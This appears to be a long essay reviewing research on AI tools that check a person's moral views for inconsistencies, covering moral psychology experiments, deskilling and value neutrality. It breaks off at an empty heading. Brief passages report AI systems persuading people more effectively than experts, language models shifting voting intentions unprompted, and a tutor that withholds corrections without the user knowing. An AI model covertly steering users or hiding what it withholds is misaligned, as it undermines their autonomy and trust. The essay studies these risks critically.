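Horne, Powell and Hummel (2015), in *A Single Counterexample Leads to Moral Belief Revision*, tested the principle that when lives are at stake, people should "always take whatever means necessary to save the most lives". Most people agree with this principle. One group of participants judged a story about saving five dying patients by killing one person for his organs, which nearly everyone thinks is wrong. The other group got an unrelated story. Both groups then rated the principle on a slider. The people who had judged the transplant case agreed with it less, by about 0.8 standard deviations. About six hours later, without seeing the story again, they still agreed with it less, by about 0.6 standard deviations.

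Of the 195 people who started, only 67 came back for the second part, although their first ratings didn't differ reliably from those of the people who dropped out. A second experiment began with 373 people and ended with 117. This time, some participants rated the principle only after the delay. If one of them who had read the transplant story were paired at random with one who hadn't, the one who hadn't would give the principle the higher rating about 67% of the time (50% would mean no effect). So people seem to have revised their view of the principle even though nobody asked them about it when they read the story.

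The experiments compared groups instead of asking the same people before and after, so they can't show how many individuals changed their minds. Horne and colleagues also concede that some participants may not have had killing an innocent person in mind when they read "whatever means necessary". For those participants, the transplant case may only have shown what the sentence covered. Similarly, if the bullfight makes our person less sure of A, she may be giving up a belief or finding out that she never believed anything so broad. The experiments also never asked about the transplant case again, so they could detect people giving up the principle but not people changing their verdict on the case.

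Nobody told the participants that they had contradicted themselves. Horne and colleagues think this partly explains the result, since people tend to dismiss or distort outside evidence but find it harder to dismiss a clash between two of their own beliefs. *Imaginative Thought*, a review, fits the first of these claims, as it describes most people as resistant to changing their moral judgments even when they hear opposing reasons. An AI auditor's flag falls between the two cases, because a machine points out a conflict within the person's own beliefs. Horne and colleagues expect that people with strong convictions, especially ones they have expressed in public, may deny that the case is relevant to the principle.

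Showing people their conflicting statements together may do more to make them consistent than warning them about the conflict. In a recent series of online experiments, the last with 1,313 people, participants judged pairs of morally equivalent cases and later had a chance to judge them again. They tended to become more consistent, and did so more often when both cases appeared on one screen than when they appeared one after the other. There was no strong evidence that explicitly prompting participants to check their own consistency helped further. *Do Whales Have Hair?* (2025) reports a similar result for general knowledge, in two experiments with 500 and 274 people. Participants held inconsistent beliefs when they didn't have both in mind at once, and tended to correct them when they did.

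If this holds up, a plain list would replace much of what an auditor does for simple pairs of statements. It would probably help less with A, B, C and D, because no two of them conflict and the person has to combine three to see the problem. It would probably help very little if the four statements were scattered through a list of fifty.

People are also more likely to recognise an inconsistency in someone else's moral judgments than in their own. *Do people better recognize inconsistencies in others' moral judgments than their own?* (Luptakova, Galizzi and colleagues, 2025) reports this result from two experiments with 814 and 1,623 people, broadly representative of the UK population. Making participants accountable to others didn't change the result, and the time they spent on the task explained only a small part of it. According to LSE's *New paper by Alex Voorhoeve and colleagues in Psychological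 and Behavioural Science* (2025), the researchers see the result as a reason to ask other people to scrutinise our moral views.

That is a decent argument for having an auditor, since it can play the part of the other person. But it also suggests that our person will reject some correct flags, because she will be less likely to see a conflict between statements when they are her own. The auditor could present the same statements as a stranger's and ask her whether they conflict.

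### Reasons that come afterwards

Hall, Johansson and Strandberg (2012), in *Lifting the Veil of Morality*, used a magic trick to reverse people's answers to a survey of their moral opinions. They gave 160 volunteers the survey on a clipboard. When a volunteer turned back to the first page to discuss the answers, a hidden patch of paper had changed two of the statements into their opposites. Someone who had agreed that governments should not monitor people's e-mail would now appear to have agreed that they should. About 69% of the volunteers missed at least one of the two changes, and about half argued clearly for the opposite of what they had said a few minutes earlier.

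Some participants may have noticed the false feedback and been too polite to mention it, and others may have cared little about the question. But in a 2018 experiment on political attitudes, Strandberg and colleagues found that this kind of false feedback also shifted people's later answers. The shift was larger when people had explained the false answer, and some of it remained a week later. So the arguments people made up had some effect on what they later believed.

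This makes asking the person to confirm her list a weaker safeguard than it looks. If a language model turns "I don't think he's right" into "he's right", she might confirm the sentence and then defend it with some skill. The auditor should keep her exact words next to every translation. The same problem affects the auditor's record of why she gave something up. She may write "meat is more than a minor pleasure" and mean it, but she could have produced an equally fluent reason for giving up A.

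Sometimes people run out of reasons for a moral judgment but keep it anyway, which psychologists call moral dumbfounding. *Just wrong?* describes a standard way of testing for this. Participants read about a behaviour, rate how wrong it is and then see three counterarguments, each refuting a common reason for calling it wrong. After each one, they say whether they still think the behaviour is wrong and whether they have a reason. Finally, they can choose the answer "It's wrong but I can't think of a reason".

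An auditor shouldn't treat a person's failure to give a reason for a moral judgment as a fault in itself. She contradicts herself only if she also says that every moral judgment needs a reason she can state. Otherwise she has just shown that she can't explain herself, which is true of most people about most things. The test also gives her arguments for only one side, so if she gave in at the third counterargument, that would be a result of debating and not of checking.

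### The first answer holds

Schwitzgebel and Cushman (2012) tested whether philosophers do any better. They asked people about versions of the trolley problem, in which someone can save five people but one other person will die. In "Switch" cases, that person dies as a side effect, for example when someone diverts a runaway trolley onto another track. In "Push" cases, someone kills the person by direct contact, for example by shoving him into the trolley's path. People were more likely to rate the two cases alike if they judged Push first.

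More than 300 of the participants were professional philosophers, and the order affected them about as much as it affected other academics and the general public. It also affected which general principles the philosophers endorsed at the end. In a 2015 follow-up, the effect didn't shrink when philosophers had to wait and think about other versions of the case, or when they said they were experts on the issue. So even a person who knows the reasoning an auditor would walk her through can reach a different conclusion depending on which case comes first.

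Richmond Campbell and Victor Kumar think that order effects show people trying to be consistent. On their view, someone who has condemned the action in Push sees no relevant difference in Switch, so she condemns that too. Rehren and Blunden (2024), in *Let's not get ahead of ourselves*, doubt this. They point out that the experiments don't measure reasoning and that psychologists have other explanations. For example, the first case may simply draw attention to a causal structure that people then look for in the second. The effect is also small. Judging Push first moved the average rating of Switch by half a point on a seven-point scale.

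If Campbell and Kumar are right, people tend to keep the answer they have already given and adjust the next one to fit. Whoever picks the first question then has some influence over how people resolve an inconsistency, as in the invented example where starting with meat or with the bullfight led to opposite conclusions. In the transplant experiments, people revised a principle to fit a case, while in the trolley experiments they moved their verdict about one case towards their verdict about another. Neither result suggests a fixed habit of dropping principles or of dropping verdicts that an auditor could warn people about.

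Half a point wouldn't make many people give up meat, but small shifts could add up if they last and people return to the issue often enough. Rehren and Blunden conclude that nobody knows whether this happens, because they found no studies that followed the same people over time. The six hours in the transplant experiments provide only limited evidence. Someone who used an auditor every week would return to the same issues far more often than most people do, so a bias too small to matter in one session might matter after a year.

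A systematic review cited by Rehren and Blunden found that most experiments encouraging or inhibiting reflection had no significant effect on moral judgments. Almost 80% of the studies in the review used dilemmas about sacrificing one person to save others, so the results may not apply to everyday questions such as eating meat. *Consequences and Convictions* examined real controversies by having participants reflect on consequences. In the larger of its two experiments, views shifted equally in progressive and conservative directions. This is reassuring for anyone who worries that reflection favours one side, but it is weaker evidence that nobody gets pushed, because shifts in opposite directions cancel out in an average.

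### Advice and questions from a machine

Early research on AI and moral judgment was about advice. Krügel, Ostermaier and Uhl (2023), in *ChatGPT's inconsistent moral advice influences users' judgment*, gave 767 Americans a trolley dilemma with advice written by ChatGPT. Some of the advice was for sacrificing one person to save five and some was against, because ChatGPT had argued both ways when the researchers asked it repeatedly. Participants' judgments moved towards whichever advice they read, even when they knew it came from a chatbot. Yet 80% said they would have given the same answer without it. When participants guessed what they would otherwise have said, their guesses still leaned towards the advice.

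The chatbot is old, but the finding that people underestimate its influence probably still holds. In a 2025 follow-up, the same researchers found that people didn't follow advice more readily when it came with reasons. They suggest that advice offers an easy way out of a dilemma. An auditor's suggested repair would offer the same way out. If it tells someone to drop one of her conflicting views, she may do so because it ends the discomfort, whether or not the explanation is any good.

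AI systems have since become much more persuasive. In *AI systems out-persuade expert humans* (June 2026), Hackenburg and colleagues found that AI out-persuaded debate champions and was nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at getting people to donate real money. An auditor isn't supposed to persuade anyone of a moral view, but if it runs on a similar model, it still has that ability, which could affect which follow-up question it asks or how serious it makes a conflict sound.

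The obvious next step is to study a system that asks questions and never argues for an answer. Recent tools come close but don't quite do this. Hohnen-Ford, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Can Generative AI help people navigate Radical Moral Disagreements?*, built a prototype called CONSIDER for subjects such as abortion and war. One AI agent asks the user what she believes, why, and how strongly, then writes a summary for her to confirm or change. Another agent draws up an opposing set of values. A third argues with her from that position, asks her to clarify her reasons, and tries to find out whether they disagree about facts or values. At the end she gets an analysis of the conversation.

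Sixteen experts tried CONSIDER in February 2026, and their comments produced a list of risks. It includes "entrenchment", where a challenge makes a user hold her view more firmly, and "play-to-win engagement", where she treats the conversation as a contest. She might also adopt the system's wording of her views instead of her own, which seems likely given how easily people defended answers they hadn't given. CONSIDER hasn't been tried with ordinary users, and such a trial would test its questions and opposing arguments together, so it couldn't show the effect of the questions alone. The small pilot of *Critical Inker*'s Socratic chatbot didn't measure whether anyone reasoned better.

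No published trial from 2025 or 2026 appears to separate the effects of consistency checking from those of persuasion. It would be hard to separate them just by measuring opinions before and after. Hohnen-Ford and colleagues give the example of someone who moves from 7 to 4 on an immigration scale after talking to an AI. She may have reconsidered, may be tired, or may be deferring to something that sounded authoritative, and her score would be the same in each case. Similarly, if our person gives up D after an audit, that alone doesn't show whether the auditor helped her think or talked her out of it.

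### Practice or dependence

Even if audits help people find and fix their contradictions, they might leave people worse at doing it alone. In 2015 the philosopher Shannon Vallor called this kind of loss moral deskilling. She argued that moral skills need repeated practice in the right conditions, and that people could lose them if technology takes that practice away, much as factory machines made some craft skills rare. She also thought technology could improve moral skills if we designed it to.

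Landes, Voinea and Uszkai (2024), in *Rage against the authority machines*, apply the argument to artificial moral advisers. People who always follow a satnav get worse at finding their way, which may be acceptable if they get better at something more useful. But Landes and colleagues deny that other skills could make up for the loss of moral ones, which they consider valuable in themselves. Like Lara and Deckers, they also worry that users would be no better off once the machine was switched off.

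For Vallor, acting well takes careful attention to what is morally important in a situation, such as noticing that a joke has hurt somebody. An auditor leaves that to the person and takes over a different job, checking whether a set of statements fits together. Most people rarely do this anyway, so they have less practice to lose. But someone who audits her views every week might start to pay less attention to whatever she can't write down as a statement.

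Landes and colleagues distinguish learning by deference from learning by inspiration. If Rahij tells Sonja that it is raining and she takes his word for it, she learns by deference. If he points at the window and she sees the rain for herself, she learns by inspiration. Landes and colleagues want moral advisers to be "inspiration machines", which get users to see reasons for themselves, rather than "authority machines", which give advice for users to follow.

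They argue that understanding carries over to new cases. A child who knows only that her teacher forbids stealing from friends won't know what to think about borrowing without asking, but she may if she understands what is wrong with stealing. They also draw on Iskra Fileva, who argues that we owe it to other people to use our own moral judgment, because a community in which everyone defers is less likely to notice when the authority is wrong. A third argument comes from virtue ethics. Someone who goes vegan only because a philosopher friend told her to may be doing the right thing, but she hasn't become more compassionate.

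These arguments are more convincing against advisers than against auditors. When the person in our example accepts that A, B, C and D can't all be true, she doesn't defer to anyone about ethics. She could defer about logic if she trusts the auditor's flag without following the proof, but the proof is only eight lines long and she can check it herself. Landes and colleagues also count something as moral enhancement only if it improves people's motives. An auditor isn't designed to do that, since holding consistent beliefs doesn't by itself make people more willing to make sacrifices for others.

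They admit that questions don't guarantee inspiration. "Are you sure you want to order steak instead of vegan pizza?" is a question, but it plainly implies what the user should order. So would an auditor's question "Do you really want to keep D?" The user needs to take the machine's output seriously enough to think about it, without simply obeying it. In another of their examples, Sonja laughs when a colleague who always jokes that she has botched her statistics says it again, but she checks her work when a statistician says the same thing. If an auditor's flags were right only a third of the time, users would soon stop taking them seriously.

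Lara is more optimistic about questioning. He thinks it "foreseeable" that people who practise with his Socratic assistant, SocrAI, will learn to make decisions critically without it, but he doesn't report a trial of this prediction. He also expects that many users won't enjoy having their beliefs questioned, and that only people who already agree, at least somewhat, that the unexamined life is not worth living will be willing to take part. If so, the people who volunteer for a trial may be the ones who need the training least.

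Some of the best evidence on this comes from school mathematics. In *Generative AI without guardrails can harm learning*, Bastani and colleagues (2025) studied nearly a thousand high-school students in Turkey. Students who practised with an ordinary chat version of GPT-4 did 48% better on the practice problems than students without it, but 17% worse on a later exam without AI. Another group used a version that gave hints, written with teachers' help, instead of answers. They did 127% better than the students without AI in practice, and about as well as them in the exam. Moral reasoning may be different, but Lara's argument depends on the questions leaving people better off than no help at all, and in this study the hints mostly prevented the harm without improving exam results.

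No study seems to have measured whether an AI that checks moral views leaves people with a lasting skill. The transplant experiments tracked a belief for six hours and did not test a skill. Hohnen-Ford and colleagues call for controlled experiments and longer-term studies of tools like theirs, to be done after the prototype.

### An experiment that could settle it

Researchers could separate checking from persuasion by showing people the same faults with and without a suggested repair. To keep the faults the same, they would first look for people who accept all six of statements A to F, and then assign them to groups at random:

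| Group | What each person sees |
|---|---|
| Control | The six statements on one screen, and a request to say more about each |
| Flags only | The same screen, plus a flag and a short proof for each of the two conflicts |
| Flags and a repair (half of this group) | The same flags and proofs, plus a suggestion to give up A |
| Flags and a repair (other half) | The same flags and proofs, plus a suggestion to give up D and E |

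Everyone would spend the same amount of time on the task. The control group would see the statements side by side because this layout alone may make people more consistent, and its effect would otherwise be attributed to the flags. Within each flagged group, half the people would see the meat conflict first and half would see the bullfight conflict first.

Researchers should first measure what people give up. Suppose 40% of the flags-only group drop A, compared with 60% of those given the suggestion to drop it and 25% of those given the other suggestion. The difference in suggestions would then have shifted the share who drop A by 35 percentage points, without adding anything to the proof. Researchers should also ask people how much the suggestion influenced them, to see whether they underestimate its influence as ChatGPT's users did.

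The more important measurement comes a month later, when everyone gets short sets of statements on other subjects and has to find the conflicts without any AI. One set could be:

- It is wrong to make people pay for a stranger's carelessness.
- Using taxes to rescue careless climbers makes people pay for a stranger's carelessness.
- Using taxes to rescue careless climbers is not wrong.

These three statements can't all be true. A matching set would change the first to "It is usually wrong…", which makes the three consistent. The test needs both consistent and inconsistent sets, because someone who had only learned to be suspicious would call every set inconsistent. With five sets of each kind, she would find all five conflicts and raise five false alarms. If the score is conflicts found minus false alarms, she gets zero.

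Participants should also write a short argument about an issue they haven't discussed before, because avoiding a contradiction in your own writing is harder than spotting one in three clear sentences. The graders shouldn't know which group each participant was in.

If Lara is right, the flags-only group will do better than the control group in the later test. If people who got suggested repairs did worse than people who got only flags, that would support the idea that giving people the answer deprives them of some of the practice. If the control group did as well as the other groups, the auditor would have taught people nothing they couldn't have learned using a sheet of paper.

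The study would need about 385 people in each of its three conditions at the end to have the usual 80% chance of detecting a rise from 50% to 60% in the share of people who find a given conflict. Only about a third of participants in the transplant experiments came back, even on the same day. At that rate, the researchers would have to start with nearly 3,500 people who all accept A to F, and it would be cheaper to pay people properly to return.

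A single session probably can't build or destroy a skill, so the groups should repeat the exercise weekly for a few months, with different statements each time. Even that may be too short to detect deskilling, which could take years. Researchers could follow people who keep using an auditor after the study ends, but those people will have chosen to do so and may differ from everyone else in ways that affect the results.

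## Whether purely logical help can be value-neutral

Suppose such a trial went well, and people who saw flags without suggested repairs got better at finding contradictions by themselves. A developer might then offer the auditor to schools, churches and political parties, and promise all of them that it takes no side in ethics. The promise rests on a short argument:

1. Logic has no moral content.
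2. The auditor applies only logic.
3. Whatever applies only rules without moral content favours no moral view.
4. So the auditor favours no moral view.

The argument looks valid, so anyone who doubts its conclusion has to reject a premise or find a word whose meaning changes between steps.

### Prior's New Zealanders

Premise 1 is close to Hume's Law, the thesis that nobody can derive an "ought" from an "is". If purely factual statements never imply a moral one, then logic can't produce moral conclusions by itself.

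In 1960 the logician Arthur Prior showed that a simple version of this thesis fails. "Tea-drinking is common in England" implies "Tea-drinking is common in England or all New Zealanders ought to be shot," because an "or" statement is true whenever one of its halves is. If the longer statement is moral, then we have derived a moral statement from a factual one. If it is factual, we can combine it with another factual statement, "Tea-drinking is not common in England," and the two imply that all New Zealanders ought to be shot. Either way, something moral has followed from facts alone. (Prior was a New Zealander.)

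Restall and Russell (2010) reply in *Barriers to Consequence* that the same trick works against barriers that hardly anyone doubts. Few people think that statements about the past imply statements about the future, yet "it rained yesterday" implies "it rained yesterday or it will rain tomorrow." So the trick seems to show only that sorting every statement into two categories is too crude. Roughly, we could call a statement descriptive if changing only the norms never changes whether it is true, and normative if, whenever it is true, some change in the norms would make it false. Under these definitions, Prior's mixed statement is neither.

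*How to prove Hume's Law* (Russell 2021) proves a precise version of the law as one case of a general theorem about barriers to entailment. Russell's 2023 book, *Barriers to entailment*, develops the comparison with other barriers. Pigden calls the book brilliant in a 2025 review, also titled *Barriers to Entailment*.

Vranas (2010), in *Comments on Greg Restall & Gillian Russell's "Barriers to Implication"*, objects that "A is necessary" implies "A is obligatory", which would take us from a descriptive statement to a normative one. The implication holds in standard deontic logic, because whatever is true in every world is also true in every world that the norms allow. In that logic, then, it ought to be that 2 + 2 = 4. No one has to do anything to fulfill this duty, but it shows that a logic of obligation can have normative consequences of its own.

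Even a proof of Hume's Law would do little to help the developer, because an auditor doesn't start from facts alone. Once a person has accepted A, she can use ordinary logic to conclude from facts about farms that buying the meat is wrong, and the moral content of that conclusion comes from A. So premise 1 is safe for ordinary logic, but less safe for deontic logic, whose axioms can include assumptions about duty that some people reject.

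### What the auditor adds to logic

Premise 2 is false of any auditor that most people could use. Before it can test the remark about fur, the auditor has to supply a missing premise, and the possible premises have different implications for eating meat. It needs axiom D to turn two clashing duties into a contradiction, and people who believe in moral dilemmas reject that axiom. To call a bullfight and a dogfight alike, it has to decide which of their differences matter. To decide how sure to be before raising a conflict, it has to weigh the harm of missing a conflict against the harm of raising a false one. If it recommends one of the seven repairs of A to F, it needs a rule for ranking them, and different rules give different answers about eating meat.

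A developer could avoid nearly all of this by having the user write her views as formulas and choose a logic, then returning every minimal conflict set without comment. Premise 2 would then be close to true. But the product would be a theorem prover, and theorem provers have existed for decades without helping many people make everyday decisions.

### Who gets the flags

Premise 3 fails even for that product, because a rule can have no moral content and still favour somebody. A minimum height for police officers doesn't mention sex, but it keeps out more women than men.

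Suppose two people have each judged the same ten lies. One believes that lying is always wrong, so she contradicts herself if she excuses even one. The other has no principle about lying and goes by how each case strikes him. His verdicts can't contradict each other, because each is about a different lie. An auditor would flag her for excusing a lie about a surprise party, but would find no contradiction if he excused every lie his friends told and condemned every lie his enemies told.

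The same thing happens in politics. Schaefer and Savulescu (2016), in *Procedural Moral Enhancement*, treat hypocrisy as a form of logical inconsistency and call the charge of hypocrisy a common and acceptable criticism. But the charge is much easier to prove against someone who has stated a standard.

A search for contradictions is likely to produce more flags for utilitarians, Kantians and others with explicit principles than for people who rely on tradition, on loyalty to particular people, or on seeing what a situation calls for. The extra flags help the first group if most are correct and burden it if most are false.

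An auditor that asks for reasons can have the opposite bias. A man might refuse to sell his grandmother's wedding ring even though he has already sold her lawnmower. His views are consistent until the auditor asks why he won't sell the ring. He answers that nobody should sell what their family leaves them, which conflicts with his sale of the lawnmower. He may not have believed that principle until he needed an answer.

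Volkman and Gabriels (2023), in *AI Moral Enhancement*, draw on Jonathan Haidt's work on moral dumbfounding to suggest that rich Western cultures don't teach people to put into words reasons that rest on sanctity, loyalty or authority. Someone who cares a lot about those things would find it harder to answer an auditor that asks for reasons than someone who cares mainly about harm. Making the auditor ask fewer or more questions mostly changes who is at a disadvantage.

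### Neutral about what, exactly?

Lara makes a narrower claim for his Socratic assistant. He says it would be neutral about substantive values, which concern what is good or right, but committed to procedural values, which concern how to reason. He wants to protect the user's autonomy, because the values she ends up with aren't really hers if a designer's moral framework steers the conversation. He also thinks procedural rules make the assistant easier to build. Substantive principles often conflict, and programmers have no agreed way to settle the conflicts, whereas demands for clear concepts and valid arguments will seldom clash.

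Lara takes part of this from Schaefer and Savulescu, who wanted to make people more likely to reach correct moral judgments without first deciding which judgments are correct. They started from a 1951 paper in which Rawls described "competent judges" by their abilities and not by their opinions or principles. They adapted his list and ended up with six features:

| Feature | What it involves |
|---|---|
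| Logical competence | Drawing valid inferences and noticing contradictions |
| Conceptual understanding | Being clear about what a moral idea means, how strong it is and what it covers |
| Empirical competence | Remembering and knowing relevant facts, and weighing evidence |
| Openness to revision | Being willing to change a view after careful reflection |
| Empathetic understanding | Grasping what an experience is like for someone else |
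| Avoiding bias | Keeping irrelevant factors out of a judgment |

An auditor needs the first of these and part of the second. The last is the hardest to call procedural. Schaefer and Savulescu define bias as considering factors that are irrelevant to a moral judgment, so somebody has to decide which factors are relevant. They admit that this is a substantive assumption, but call it "second-order" because ruling out a factor still leaves the verdict open. That is true, but it can make some verdicts harder to defend than others. If an auditor ruled out species as a relevant factor, D would become very hard to defend.

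Schaefer and Savulescu also offer a fallback definition, on which a person is biased only if she uses factors that she considers irrelevant. This definition is properly neutral, but it implies that a racist who sincerely thinks race matters isn't biased. They reply that such people are fairly rare, and that most racism now comes from people who take race into account while accepting that they shouldn't. An auditor using this definition could help those people, but not Klincewicz's John, who believes in his racism.

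### Better reasoning from bad premises

Lara anticipates the objection that his assistant would only train people to argue well for whatever they liked, as the Sophists supposedly did. He answers that people would have to give up many of the most widely accepted moral positions if they required their judgments to be consistent, conceptually precise and based on facts. He doesn't say which positions these are. If he is right, the assistant would be useful, but it would also seriously undermine some moral views and not others.

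Schaefer and Savulescu call their version of the complaint "garbage in, garbage out", and they test it on Huckleberry Finn, who might have returned Jim to slavery if he had reasoned better. They first answer that the other features on their list would help Huck. Better knowledge of the facts would undermine the racist claims he grew up with, and empathy would make Jim's suffering harder to ignore. This is a fair defence of the whole list, but it doesn't apply to an auditor that works only on logic.

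Their second answer does apply to an auditor. A person with inconsistent beliefs must be wrong about at least one of them. They argue that resolving the inconsistency should therefore leave her better off on average, unless people systematically give up true beliefs and keep false ones.

Resolving an inconsistency may not make a person right about more things on average. If exactly one of A, B, C and D is false, the person starts out right about three of the four. Reversing the false one would make her right about all four, but reversing a true one would leave her right about only two. Schaefer and Savulescu assume that she is as likely to correct herself in the right direction as in the wrong one. On that assumption, she is still right about three on average, but her chance of being right about all four rises from zero to 50%. If she instead picked a statement at random, she would have only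 a 25% chance of finding the false one, and her average would fall to 2.5.

She does better if she picks a statement at random and only stops believing it, without accepting its opposite. On average, 75% of the beliefs she keeps are then true, as before. So an auditor should at least let her suspend judgment. It also can't guarantee that a more consistent view will contain more truths, because that depends on whether she has some ability to tell which belief is mistaken.

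### Empathy and common opinion

Lara adds his own criterion, cognitive empathy, which means working out how another person thinks and feels. He distinguishes it from compassionate empathy, which includes wanting the other person not to suffer. Schaefer and Savulescu make a similar distinction for the same reason, which is that a tool that promoted sympathy would presuppose that we should relieve suffering.

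The distinction is a good one. A torturer may need cognitive empathy to know what will frighten his victim, so having it doesn't commit anyone to kindness. But Lara would supply it through virtual reality, which means somebody has to choose the scenes. Our person could spend ten minutes as a pig in a crate, a farmer about to lose his business, or a grandmother whose family has come for the roast. Each scene might be accurate, and each would probably push her towards a different answer about D. In a discussion of abortion, the designer would have to decide whether to include a scene from the foetus's perspective.

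Lara tries to keep bias out by having the avatars represent roles and not particular personalities. This reduces bias from charm and good looks, but not from the choice of roles. He also wants the criterion for two reasons that go beyond good reasoning. The first is that moral values must be open to justification from an impersonal standpoint that considers everyone's beliefs and interests equally. He treats this as a formal requirement of morality, but applying it requires deciding whether "everyone" includes cattle, and some people think they may give their own children's interests extra weight from the start. The second is that living through a scene would make users more inclined to act impersonally, so he values the technique partly for influencing users and not only for informing them.

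Schaefer and Savulescu are more cautious here. They drop Rawls's requirement that competent judges treat other people's interests as they would their own, because people respond differently to the same experience.

Lara and Deckers' earlier proposal to tell users when they depart from common sense or the law is harder to defend as procedural. They say the system should not be biased towards the common view. They worry that pure logic sometimes leads to foolish conclusions, so a warning may make someone think again. The system could also report, as a fact under empirical support, that few people share the user's view.

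But only people in the minority get the warning. A vegetarian would get it in most countries, and an opponent of slavery would have got it in Huck's town. It also isn't clear whose common sense the system would use. Lara and Deckers themselves cite a study of over two million people which found that moral judgments about driverless cars' choices varied significantly between cultures. A fairer version would tell every user how many people agree with her, even when most do, though that would still pressure her to conform.

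### Is consistency just another value?

Even a purely logical auditor depends on the assumption that inconsistency is worth pointing out. Lara and Deckers accept that someone who doesn't care about being consistent makes no logical mistake. Volkman and Gabriels go further and object that proposals which prize consistency treat the right formal values as already known. They think it can be good to be inconsistent, or at least not to be rigidly consistent. For example, killing in self-defence breaks the rule "do not kill", and Rosa Parks broke the law when she kept her seat on the bus.

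Their examples count against rigid rule-following, not consistency. Rosa Parks could consistently believe that people needn't obey unjust laws. An auditor would find an inconsistency only if she also believed that everyone must always obey the law.

The usual reply to the objection goes back to Aristotle. Anyone who argues already relies on consistency. When our person asserts D, she means to rule out the claim that buying factory-farmed meat is wrong. If she were willing to assert that claim too, her brother couldn't tell what she thought, and she would have no grounds for telling him he was mistaken. So in a conversation where she gives reasons and expects others to answer them, the auditor isn't bringing in a foreign value.

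Some philosophers, called dialetheists, think that a few contradictions are true, such as ones involving the sentence "this sentence is false". Schaefer and Savulescu answer that rejecting dialetheism isn't a moral position, and that dialetheists also need to be good at logic, though a different logic. Even if some contradictions are true, a contradiction in someone's beliefs about eating meat is unlikely to be one of them.

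The reply shows only that she can't argue for D while treating its denial as equally acceptable. It doesn't show that she ought to search the rest of her opinions for conflicts, or change them when she finds one. Schaefer and Savulescu think that someone who chooses to live with a contradiction misses "a golden opportunity" to develop a more reliable view, and that anyone who cares about being moral should be willing to change.

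This is a view about how to live, though many people would accept it. A woman whose brother may have stolen from his employer might think that loyalty forbids her to weigh the evidence as impartially as a juror would. She would disagree with Schaefer and Savulescu about ethics, not logic.

An auditor can respect that by making its flags conditional. It can say, "These four statements can't all be true, so if you want to hold only true beliefs, at least one has to go," and leave her to decide whether to do anything. Lara and Deckers make one of their demands conditional in the same way, by writing about what agents "who agree that consistency is important" will accept.

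### Aim, justification and effect

Political philosophers have had a similar argument about the state. Many liberals hold that a government shouldn't favour one idea of the good life over another, such as a religious life over a life of pleasure. Richard Arneson, who rejects this doctrine, distinguished three meanings of neutrality. Neutrality of aim means the government doesn't set out to promote one way of life over others. Neutrality of justification means it doesn't justify its policies on the grounds that one way of life is better. Neutrality of effect means its policies don't help one way of life more than another.

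A law can be neutral in its aim and justification but not in its effects. For example, a government might close the shops on Sundays so that workers can have a day off together. The law may have no religious aim, and its justification doesn't assume that Christianity is true, but it suits Christians better than it suits Jews or Muslims.

The word "favours" changes meaning in the developer's argument. If it means "aims to favour", premise 3 is plausible, but churches and parties can conclude only that nobody built the auditor to convert their members. Premise 3 is false if the word means "favours in effect", which is probably how people who hear the promise will understand it.

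In *Political Liberalism* (1993), Rawls gave up on neutrality of effect, accepting that even just institutions influence which ways of life last and attract followers. Joseph Raz, who thought governments should help people live well, argued in *The Morality of Freedom* (1986) that whether someone acts neutrally depends on the baseline. Telling our person about the conflict over meat disturbs D if the baseline is her being left alone with A to F. But if the baseline is what she would think after noticing everything her views imply, saying nothing protects D.

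Leaving people's views unchanged on average isn't a good target for a neutral system. Stray (2025), in *A Practical Definition of Political Neutrality for AI*, points out that a system trained to do this would also have to prevent changes that people had good reasons to make, perhaps by hiding facts or lying. He describes an experiment by Yujin Potter and colleagues in early 2024, in which talking about politics with language models moved people's voting intentions towards Joe Biden by up to two percentage points, although nobody had told the models to persuade. Stray doesn't treat the shift alone as evidence of bias, because it matters whether good arguments or selective ones produced it. By the same reasoning, an auditor that makes some people give up meat isn't biased if they do so because they followed the proof.

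An auditor can be neutral in its aim, since its developers can sincerely have no preference about what anyone concludes about bullfights, although outsiders will find that hard to verify. Some design choices, such as which conflict to raise first, can also be justified on neutral grounds. But as the example of meat and the bullfight showed, equally neutral reasons can support rules that lead the same person to opposite conclusions, and those reasons don't settle which rule to use. If the developers choose after seeing where each rule leads, their aim may stop being neutral too. Other choices, such as how to weigh a missed conflict about meat against a false flag, have no neutral justification.

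AI laboratories' published rules for contested questions mostly concern aim and presentation. In its January 2026 constitution for Claude, Anthropic asks for balanced information on political questions and discourages unsolicited opinions. The 2025 versions of OpenAI's Model Spec forbid the model to steer users in pursuit of its own agenda. An auditor could follow both documents and still always raise the bullfight first. The laboratories don't aim for complete neutrality either. Stray notes that they all try to make their models "harmless", for example by preventing racist answers, and he thinks AI systems neither can nor should be free of values.

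### Disclosure, settings and rival auditors

If an auditor can't avoid these choices, its developer can at least disclose them. Each flag could come with a note such as "This conflict exists only if a cheap burger counts as a luxury." Lara would let users pause the dialogue at any time and ask for the origin and authority of the data behind a question. Disclosure is probably the easiest response, and every auditor should do some of it. Its main drawback is the attention it demands, since a user with fifty flags won't read fifty notes. It also can't cover conflicts that the auditor failed to find.

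It may also get in the way of good teaching. Lara sees no problem if his assistant learns that the best way to make a user more precise is to leave her inaccuracies uncorrected and follow her argument to the end. That might work well, but the user wouldn't know that the assistant was withholding corrections.

Developers could also let the user set the logic, the generality of the premises and the threshold for flags. Berber (2025), in *AI-Aided Moral Enhancement*, considers assistants that work from values the user enters. She finds that they respect autonomy, including the freedom to choose wrongly, but that someone who enters bad values may only get better at acting on them. If designers ban those values, they take away part of that freedom. An auditor's settings raise the same problem, since a user who turns off axiom D, asks for the narrowest possible premises and sets a high threshold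 will hardly ever hear that she is wrong. Berber is more hopeful that people who see where their values lead may start to question them.

Volkman and Gabriels propose several mentors who are open about their outlooks, instead of a single neutral voice. They object that the real Socrates was "a philosopher, not a neutral librarian", with his own point of view. Their system would include a virtual Socrates, Epictetus and Confucius, along with some more recent thinkers, who would debate with the user and with each other. The user would act as editor and publisher of the resulting conversation. Developers could add one mentor at a time. Volkman and Gabriels think the technology is close, and mention a version of GPT-3 trained on Daniel Dennett's work that produced prose experts often mistook for his.

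Mentors like these would argue for moral conclusions, so they aren't auditors. But a developer could borrow the idea and run several auditors with different policies. One might supply general premises and accept axiom D, while another supplied narrow premises and allowed for moral dilemmas. Both should report the same two conflicts in A to F as written, but they might disagree about the remark on fur. She would then know that the flag depended on a policy and not just on what she had said.

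This would give her a lot to read. Volkman and Gabriels concede that a "bewildering array" of perspectives could make moral improvement harder, but they don't mind, because they think a philosopher's job is to make things harder. Berber worries that users would become indecisive or conclude that no moral principle is valid. Somebody also has to choose which outlooks to include. And if users could pick one auditor and ignore the rest, Stray's complaint about offering each community its own AI would apply, because people would end up in "congenial filter bubbles".

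### Asking both sides

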